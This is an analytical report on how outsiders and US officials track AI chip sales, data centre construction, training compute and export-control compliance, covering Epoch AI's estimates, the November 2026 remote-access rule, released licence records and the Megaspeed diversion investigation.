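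Most of that was for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) and some for the older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200). The table assumes a 20% share for Hopper and an even split of the remainder between the two Blackwell chips, which is close to Epoch AI's reading of the executives' comments. The prices are midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.

| Chip | Revenue ($ billion) | Price per chip | Chips |
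|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 6.56 | $25,600 | 256,000 |
| H20 | 0.65 | $11,400 | 57,000 |
| B200 | 12.79 | $37,200 | 344,000 |
| B300 | 12.79 | $43,200 | 296,000 |
| **Total** | **32.79** | | **953,000** |

Price is the least certain input. The same revenue implies 1.09 million chips at the bottom of Epoch AI's price ranges and about 830,000 at the top. Prices are hard to estimate partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server sells for 38% more than the chips alone, and Epoch AI does not know exactly how many buyers paid for the extra parts.

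The last step is to divide the chips between calendar quarters. Of the fiscal quarter's 91 days, 64 fell before 1 July, so assuming a constant rate of sales, 670,000 of the chips belong to the second calendar quarter and 283,000 to the third. When sales are growing, this method puts slightly too many chips in the earlier quarter.

### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counts the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low.

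The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 6.84 million in the model and 7 million in Nvidia's figures. They cancel less well in computing power, because a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. In H100-equivalents, the model's total is 10.7 million, 7% below Nvidia's 11.5 million, which is impressive for an estimate made entirely from outside the company.

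The Hopper figure is a weaker test of the model because it matches Nvidia's disclosure partly as a result of Epoch AI's adjustments. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its code had been using higher prices than intended. Correcting the mistake gave an estimate of more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the estimate almost back to its original value.

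The Blackwell gap is probably the better guide to the method's accuracy, and Epoch AI has not fully explained it. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high. Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than the model allows for.

### Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and until recently kept them for its own data centres, so there is no sales revenue to base an estimate on. But it buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which publishes its AI chip revenue. Broadcom earned roughly $8 billion to $8.5 billion from custom AI chips in 2024. Meta disclosed spending $987 million with Broadcom that year, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

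Epoch AI then estimates the price by adding up the costs of silicon, memory, packaging and other parts and applying Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at a 60% margin. Epoch AI's range for the margin is 50% to 65%, which would put the price between $2,000 and $2,857, so uncertainty about the margin alone can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%.

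AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure. It disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but in most quarters Epoch AI has to estimate their share of the combined revenue. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI used a range of 25% to 40%.

Amazon publishes no revenue figure for its Trainium chips that Epoch AI could use in this way. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the stock of Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million by estimating the number at two large data-centre sites and guessing what share of Amazon's total they held. In February Amazon announced a total of 1.4 million. Epoch AI's estimate of about a million chips at the two sites is consistent with that total, but it overestimated the number elsewhere.

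Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. For 2025, these range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses 800,000 because SemiAnalysis published far more detail and because the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

Epoch AI describes its Nvidia estimates as the most reliable and its Amazon estimates as the least. Since Amazon's announcement, the Huawei estimates look less reliable to me than either.

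These estimates rest entirely on analysts' figures, which differ by a factor of four, and there is no company total to check them against. Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese chip designer, does publish a total. Its annual report gives sales of 117,436 units for 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about 110,000 of them to the company's data-centre chip. But because the report is annual, a chip sold in January can go uncounted for more than a year.

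None of these accounts shows where the chips ended up. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* partly fills that gap, estimating that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates of all the compute available to China, one based on supply and one on demand. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within a factor of ten.

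### How late the accounts arrive

Nvidia published its results for the quarter shown in the table on 27 August 2025. A chip sold on the first day of the quarter, 28 April, therefore appeared in the public accounts 121 days later, and one sold on the last day appeared 31 days later. The average delay is 76 days, almost the same as if a company reported to a regulator each quarter and had 30 days to file.

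Epoch AI needs further time to estimate chip sales from financial accounts. It first released its sales data on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and the Nvidia figures then ran to late October 2025. Chips sold on 28 July, the first day of that fiscal quarter, therefore appeared in the data 164 days later, and those sold on the last day appeared 74 days later.

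A first release takes longer than an update, and Epoch AI has since become quicker. It last updated the sales files on 24 November 2026. Its *AI chips* page lists an estimate, published on 4 November, of about 800,000 Google TPUs for the third quarter of 2026. At publication, the oldest sales in that estimate were 126 days old if it covers the calendar quarter, or about six months old if it covers Broadcom's fiscal quarter, which ends around the start of August.

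Epoch AI's first figures may also be wrong. Its January estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 1.1 million too high. Amazon announced its total on 5 February 2026, and Epoch AI corrected the estimate on 23 March. Also in January, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% after experts commented on its assumptions. In April it found that its data on chip owners had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

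Sales figures also leave out chips that are finished but unsold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. An overseer estimating how many chips could soon reach a country would need to count unsold chips too.

### Monthly figures

TSMC, which makes almost all advanced AI chips, publishes its monthly revenue around the 10th of the following month. With a 30-day reporting period and a 10-day filing delay, revenue is published an average of 25 days after it is earned, and at most 40 days after.

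The figures also cover an earlier stage of production. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the silicon for an AI chip about ten weeks before the chip's designer sells it, so even in the worst case the revenue from that silicon becomes public about a month before the sale.

The monthly figure is a single total for everything TSMC makes, including phone processors. TSMC breaks revenue down by manufacturing process only once a quarter, and phone and AI chips share the same processes. The number of silicon wafers is also uncertain. When Epoch AI divided TSMC's quarterly revenue by an estimated price per wafer, its 2025 totals for the most advanced process were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. An overseer can treat a jump in monthly revenue as a sign that more chips may be coming, but can't tell from it whose chips they are.

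Customs statistics are often monthly too. Taiwan publishes its export figures within about ten days of the end of the month, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) have charted monthly world imports of AI-related goods. These records give the country of destination, which company accounts mostly lack. But World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* explains that the customs codes cover processors, memory and computers of all kinds, and cannot separate AI chips from ordinary ones. The values also combine price and quantity, so a rise in prices can look like a rise in shipments.

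Monthly data have not yet produced a fast public estimate. On 27 October 2026 Epoch AI launched a database that uses customs records to estimate which countries receive AI chips. It estimates the United States' share of computing power since 2022 at 72%. The data ended in June, according to Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week*, so the newest were almost four months old at launch.

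Customs records are more useful for finding discrepancies after the event. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

### Data centres from above

A data centre gives much more warning than a chip sale. Construction takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years before a site starts operating, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), and the work is visible from space.

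Epoch AI uses images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to see when builders clear the land and put on roofs. These images are free and frequent but not very sharp, so it needs high-resolution commercial images to count and measure the cooling units and their fans. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can draw.

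According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a site's total power is typically about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, so a 1,000-megawatt (MW) site has about 770 MW for computing. Epoch AI also estimates that a site draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 1,000 MW would support about 700,000 of them.

Permits can fill in what the images do not show. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, Epoch AI combined images of cooling equipment with land-use maps and gas turbine permits, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. 404 Media, which first published the article, notes that state and local laws differ and some construction records are not public.

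Other researchers may find Epoch AI's work hard to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but gives little detail on how to interpret the satellite images. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an analysis of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. The analysis describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably does not hold powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of computing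 equipment. Epoch AI compared this figure with the capacity of the site's electrical substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW), according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

The images also show signs that buildings are running. One shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured ghost images around them, which means they were turning when the satellite passed.

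Cooling capacity sets only an upper limit on the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page allows for empty racks by using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area. That reduces 286 MW to 217 MW, close to the 216 MW Epoch AI gives for all four buildings. To work out which chips are inside, Cottier and Bye looked at what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimate that the three buildings now in operation hold 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

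| Date | Event | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| 24 February 2025 | First building structurally complete | 0 |
| 11 June 2025 | First building operating | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Second building operating | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | Third building operating | 81,000 |
| 22 December 2026 (projected) | Fourth building operating | 104,000 |
| 17 February 2028 (projected) | Fifth building operating | 141,000 |

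Land clearing came 20 months before the first building opened. According to a local government notice, Huawei completed an acceptance filing for the fourth building around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI added three months for installing servers to project when that building would open. An overseer who read the notice would have had about three months' warning of another 23,000 H100-equivalents.

Only someone who is already watching gets that warning. Epoch AI's report came out 17 months after the first building opened, and its newest image was 78 days old. Gaps between images also make the dates uncertain. The second building was not running at full capacity on 5 March 2026 and was operating on 12 May, so it could have started at any time in those 68 days. More frequent images would narrow that range but would cost more.

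The number of chips is much less certain than the power. Cottier and Bye's 90% interval for the three buildings runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, 81,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 36 days, while 36,000 would take 80 days and 141,000 would take 21. Cottier and Bye consider their estimate plausible because it would account for only 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold. But that sales total comes from the same analysts' estimates they used to work out what chips the buildings hold, so it is not an independent check. Running fans are not evidence of training either, because chips also need cooling when they are used to answer users' questions.

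### Training runs

Epoch AI estimates training compute with the same two methods that the European Commission gives to providers, one based on chip-hours and the other on six operations per parameter per token. A provider has the inputs on file, but an outsider has to find or guess them.

With good inputs, the two methods agree fairly well. In July 2024 Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported 30.84 million H100-hours, which at 40% utilisation comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The results differ by 17%, and both are well above 10^25 and well below 10^26.

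Few leading developers now publish that much. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data. Outsiders then have to infer the inputs from press reports, the developer's known clusters, or the model's price and speed. If the guesses for parameters and tokens could each be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of four. Epoch AI grades its confidence in such estimates by the width of a 90% interval. If an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could be off by a factor of three either way, the true figure could be from 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, and outsiders could not tell whether the run had crossed the EU threshold.

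Epoch AI's estimates also have to wait until a model is released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Epoch AI puts the run at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would have passed 10^25 FLOP roughly halfway through its 90 to 100 days. Even a perfect estimate on release day would have come about eight months after the crossing. A model that its developer uses only internally might never appear in a public database.

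By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, and the number has certainly grown since. Far fewer have public estimates above 10^26 FLOP. These counts are minimums because they include only models that outsiders know about and whose training compute they can estimate.

Data on chips can give only a loose upper limit on how much compute a developer could use for training. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most leading developers rent the chips they train on, so a list of owners does not show who can train a large model. In September 2026, Epoch AI began a database that estimates how much compute five leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rent or use (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Those totals cover experiments and serving users as well as training, so they cannot show whether a particular run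 has crossed a threshold.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and a year later its training run was still the largest on Epoch AI's list. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured, the biggest cluster would have more than doubled in size in that time. It seems more likely that somebody had trained a larger model without publishing enough for outsiders to tell than that nobody had trained one.

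## US export filings, licences and the November 2026 remote-access rule

Epoch AI has to infer chip sales from company accounts, but American officials receive paperwork on many sales, sometimes before the chips move. How much they receive depends on where a shipment starts, where it is going and who is buying. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added a good deal of paperwork by requiring licences for five more countries and limiting how much computing a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

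### What officials receive before a shipment

Anyone exporting AI chips from the United States has to file electronic export information through the government's Automated Export System before the goods leave. The filing names the exporter, the foreign recipient and the country of final destination, and gives the customs code, quantity, value, export-control classification and any licence number. It is due at least two hours before scheduled departure for air freight and 24 hours before loading for sea freight. Officials therefore have a record before the chips leave, but they may still take months to recognise a smuggling attempt, because a smuggler's front company can file under a respectable name and address.

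If the sale needs a licence, BIS learns of it earlier still, from the licence application, which lists the buyer, the recipients and users, the number of chips and their intended use. A 1995 executive order gives BIS and the other departments involved 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the President.

The earliest records come from fabricators such as TSMC, which make chips to other companies' designs and may not know what a design is for. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that fabricators had trouble spotting customers who understated a chip's performance, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to see the customers directly. The resulting rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), requires fabricators to presume that an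 advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and to report on dealings with newer designers. If Epoch AI is right that the silicon is ready about ten weeks before the designer sells the chip, such a report could reach BIS well ahead of any export.

The November rule removes two of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is based in China, one of the five newly controlled countries or certain other countries, according to the National Law Review. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" either, so those without individual approval from BIS face immediate disruption.

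### Why a resale abroad can go unseen

Export filings cover only goods that leave the United States, and much AI hardware never enters it. TSMC makes most of the silicon in Taiwan, and contractors elsewhere in Asia assemble many of the servers. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia generates no US filing. US export controls still apply to it, because they cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, even when those chips are built into a foreign server.

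Suppose an American company flies 100 servers to a distributor in Kuala Lumpur on 2 March 2026. Officials have the export filing that day. On 20 April the distributor sells the servers to another Malaysian company, which sells them to a buyer in Thailand on 11 May. These resales produce no filings because the servers don't pass through an American port. Under the rules at the time, neither resale needs a licence unless the seller has reason to know that the chips are for a restricted buyer or use. The Thai buyer would need a licence to send the servers to China, but a smuggler would not apply for one.

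### Licences for five countries, and monthly reports

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changes the position of both resales in that example. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. BIS can add countries to the list. (The rule writes "Super Intelligence" where most people write "artificial intelligence", following a recent executive order.)

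Buyers with headquarters in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt as long as the supplier reports the sales to BIS every month. The report is due by the first business day of the following month. It must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its classification and computing power, the quantity and the transaction date.

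These reports are much faster than quarterly ones. The report due on Monday 4 January 2027 covers December 2026, so a sale that month must be reported within 4 to 34 days, depending on its date. The average delay is 19 days, compared with 75 for a quarterly report due 30 days after the quarter ends.

In these five countries, every lawful transfer should leave a record with BIS, either in a licence application beforehand or in a report soon afterwards. This closes much of the gap for honest resellers. It also makes dishonest resellers easier to prosecute, because they can no longer claim that the sale needed no licence, but it does not reveal their sales. In countries outside the licensing rules, a resale between two permitted companies still produces no report to BIS.

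### Twelve million TPP

The more novel part of the rule applies to rented computing. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips but could rent them in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China or another listed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The list covers Macau and 24 countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

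Total processing performance (TPP) is the export-control measure of a chip's power. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

It takes 95 standard eight-chip servers to pass the limit, or 42 if they use B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. Tencent's deal for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider covers about 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit.

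At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations a second (12 million divided by 16), or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a customer would need 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP (193 days with 8-bit arithmetic) and more than ten years to reach 10^26. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and has formally withdrawn, would have allowed small orders of more than twice that size without a licence.

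### Limits on capacity and limits on training

A limit on capacity is much easier to apply in advance than a limit on training. A contract for 1,000 H100s is over 12 million TPP on the day the parties sign it, and an inspector can check it against the racks before the customer runs anything. Nobody has to estimate utilisation, define which experiments count, or work out when the total crossed a threshold. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s, BIS could know about the capacity before training starts, while a run on those chips would take 29 days to reach even the EU's threshold.

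However, capacity is a poor guide to use, because aggregate TPP doesn't account for time. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for one day has 13 times the capacity limit but can perform only about 3.5 × 10^23 operations at 40% utilisation. At the same utilisation, a customer that rents 700 H100s for two years stays under the limit and can perform more than 1.7 × 10^25, enough to cross the EU's threshold. The limit also applies to companies that only want to run models for users. That may be intentional, since BIS says it wants to restrict the running of advanced models as well as their training.

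Customers could try to stay under the limit by dividing their capacity. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work as a single pool, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several of its own connected buildings. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of 7,000, without putting any provider over the limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule does not make clear whether an operator must combine the capacity it rents to separate restricted customers.

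The rule can also apply when a Chinese company is not the direct customer. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, or merely provides it with models, the capacity can count as provided "for" the Chinese company. A data centre operator may therefore need to know who its customers' customers are. An American operator abroad has the same duties as any other.

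### What suppliers and data centres have to report

| Duty | Deadline | Contents | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for a covered shipment, resale or change of use | Before the transaction | Parties, chips and intended use | BIS |
| Report on exempt sales to American-owned buyers in the five countries | First business day of the next month | Parties, parents, destination, end users, product, TPP, quantity and date | BIS |
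| Report on computing provided only for product or content recommendations | A condition of the exclusion from licensing | Restricted company's name, aggregate TPP and checks carried out | BIS |
| Know-your-customer (KYC) records | In hand before the transaction | The data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them | Supplier |
| Notice with unlicensed transactions | For each one from 19 November 2026 | That use above the limit needs a licence, and that the recipient must follow KYC guidance | Recipient, with a record kept by the supplier |
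| Licence for existing services above the limit | 17 February 2027 | As for other licences | BIS |

The third row concerns systems that rank or suggest products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Anything that generates new text, images or software does not qualify. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists what the report must contain. Katten warns that the rule contradicts itself on ranking and suggestion systems, because its preamble says operators serving them need a licence after 90 days.

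The KYC records could be the most informative, since they describe who uses the chips after delivery, but they stay in the supplier's files until BIS asks for them. BIS has given suppliers a strong reason to collect them: if a data centre cannot or will not describe its checks, the supplier is presumed to know that the chips are for a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

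Nothing comparable operates once the chips are installed. Suppose a data centre in Germany buys 5,000 H100s for European customers in January and rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese company in June. The rule treats the June rental as a new transfer and requires the operator to get a licence first. If the operator skips this step, the supplier's January records will still look correct, and the rule requires no periodic report that would reveal the change. BIS would have to learn of it from an inspection, an informant or the operator's own staff.

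### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that already provided a "significant" volume of computing to restricted companies before 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". They must hold the licence by 17 February 2027, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that an application is not enough. The 1995 order also gives officials 90 days to decide a case. An operator that applied on the first day could therefore spend the whole period waiting for an answer, and one that first spent a month reviewing its contracts would miss the deadline if BIS took its full 90 days.

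The applications should be valuable for detection whether or not BIS approves them, because they could give it an inventory of large rentals to Chinese companies. Neither export filings nor the cloud providers' bills have so far supplied one. But the inventory will include only rentals by operators that apply, and some may decide that they do not need a licence, because the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose and, as WilmerHale notes, does not identify exactly which prohibition the licence would lift.

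### 879,868 approvals

On the day the rule took effect, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released rarely seen BIS records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) puts the requests at 3.4 million chips and the approvals at more than 879,000. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) gives the exact number of approvals as 879,868, for December 2025 to May 2026.

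BIS had these figures as it handled the applications. The public waited between 172 days (for an approval on 31 May) and 353 days (for one on 1 December). The delay comes from confidentiality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains that the Export Control Reform Act protects licence data from disclosure, but that the agency provides the data when the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee asks for it. Export filings are also confidential, and the government publishes only statistics compiled from them.

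The chips were mainly Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had moved chips below 21,000 TPP, with memory below a set speed, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule requires applicants to show, among other things, that shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped to American users. The Chinese recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

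Chips can be approved for export without being delivered. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The released records list several large buyers' orders as approved but "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

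Counting approvals as deliveries would greatly inflate estimates of Chinese computing power. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 and an MI325X has more, so the 879,868 approved chips would be at least as many H100-equivalents. That is nearly a third of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk's two estimates gave for all the compute available to China, but the true addition by July was close to nothing. Unused approvals may not lapse soon, either. BIS said in 2023 that licences generally last four years and that exporters do not fully use many of them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022*.

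Officials are better placed to compare what has left the United States with what they approved, because the filing for a licensed export must carry its licence number. The January rule also requires every shipment to meet a condition before export from the United States, which implies that these chips pass through an American port and generate a filing.

Even complete records need some interpretation, because one buyer can appear under different names. Nvidia had approval to sell 75,000 chips to Tencent, and AMD had approval to sell a similar number to Orient Power Holdings, a Tencent subsidiary. A reader who doesn't know the two are connected would count only about half of Tencent's total. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the combined figure of 150,000, along with 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.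 The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the chips approved.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast's committee saw these applications because it asked for them. Under the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that Mast introduced in December 2025, committees would get this information earlier and without asking. The Commerce Department would have to notify the responsible committees before licensing advanced AI chips for China and other adversaries, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. The bill is modelled on the existing procedure for large arms sales.

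If BIS meant to issue a licence on 1 March, the committees would hear by 30 January. Under present law they might hear months afterwards, or never if nobody asked. The notice would still describe only a proposed sale, so members would need shipping data to find out how many chips had left. It would not address chips that reach China without a licence. It would go to Congress rather than the public, although members who oppose a sale would have good reason to publicise it.

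### Whether BIS can regulate remote access

BIS advised companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because no goods, software or technology passed to the user (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale sees this as grounds to doubt whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without new legislation.

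The rule's defence is that it formally regulates the chips. BIS has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods, and requiring a licence for chips that a supplier knows will serve Chinese customers fits that practice fairly well. The rule looks more vulnerable where it covers changes after delivery. When an operator signs a new customer, the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, yet BIS has to argue that a "transfer" has taken place. If a court rejected that argument, BIS could still license new shipments but would lose its claim to be told about rentals that begin after delivery.

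BIS also says some of these arrangements were already illegal. Since October 2023 it has required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China, and it now interprets that phrase to cover a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half the computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a prohibition nobody had been able to see, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions contestable. BIS urges companies to disclose violations voluntarily, which could reveal rentals up to three years old. But a company that believed it was acting lawfully may prefer to contest the point, and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

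### Enforcement and cost

BIS has to run the new system after heavy staff turnover, a long government shutdown and slower processing of licence applications, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS did not write the rule, which Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all. BIS now has to handle applications for five more countries and for existing rentals, and read the monthly reports. Receiving those reports in 19 days will be of limited use if BIS takes another six months to compare them with earlier ones.

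For companies, the main burden is probably tracing customers. Operators have to measure the capacity they provide across linked sites, find out who ultimately benefits, and possibly renegotiate contracts that give them no right to ask. Katten advises tracking aggregate TPP for each group of related customers, and tells lenders to add export-control checks before financing a data centre. For a cloud provider with thousands of chips, this tracking extends what its billing system already does, but it is harder for an operator with 100 servers, which can easily be large enough to need a licence at the present limit.

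BIS is taking comments until January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identify the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites as points for the industry to address. Raising the limit would spare small operators, but it would also let a restricted company rent more chips from each of several unconnected providers before any of them needed a licence.

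## The Megaspeed investigation and other cases of suspected diversion

Export paperwork helps officials only if its declarations are true, so somebody has to notice and investigate when a buyer lies about where chips are going. The best-documented investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. American officials suspect that Nvidia chips it bought went on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it by early December 2026.

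### A small company with very large orders

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. 7Road sold it about five months after the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) reports that Megaspeed changed owners again in November 2023, became an official Nvidia cloud partner four days later, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times the cash it held at the end of 2023.

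Customers may have supplied much of the money. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes internal records, seen by Reuters, of $13.3 billion in deals in 2024 and 2025. One entry is a refundable $2.12 billion deposit from Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of China's Alibaba, for 615 computing systems, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. The total is not comparable with the imports because it includes deposits, loans and about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The records also do not show any hardware reaching China.

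Renting chips to Chinese customers abroad was generally lawful before the November 2026 rule, so large orders and Chinese money did not prove smuggling. Officials had to find out whether the chips had moved and whether Megaspeed was in practice a Chinese company, which could make the sales illegal even if the chips stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia says that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found a network of owners who may have ties to China (C4ADS, 2026).

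### Two years of investigation

Most of the official dates come from a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments, published on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026). Nobody has established that a diversion took place, so there is no date from which to measure the full detection lag. The table instead starts from Megaspeed's separation from 7Road in about March 2023.

| Date | Event | Lag |
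|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | Detection: 9 to 21 months from the separation to official suspicion |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales | Response: at least 4 months after the investigation opened; detection continues meanwhile |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Response: at least 5 months after the investigation opened |
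| 24 June 2025 | BIS agents check the company in Singapore and interview its chief executive | Response to the suspicion, and a further attempt at detection |
| After the check | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Response: no charges by early December 2026 |
| Late 2025 | Commerce reportedly halts its own work | Response: possible further delay |
| 17 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice publish their account | Public disclosure: at least 686 days after the investigation opened |
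| 23 November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed | Response: 517 days after the check in Singapore |

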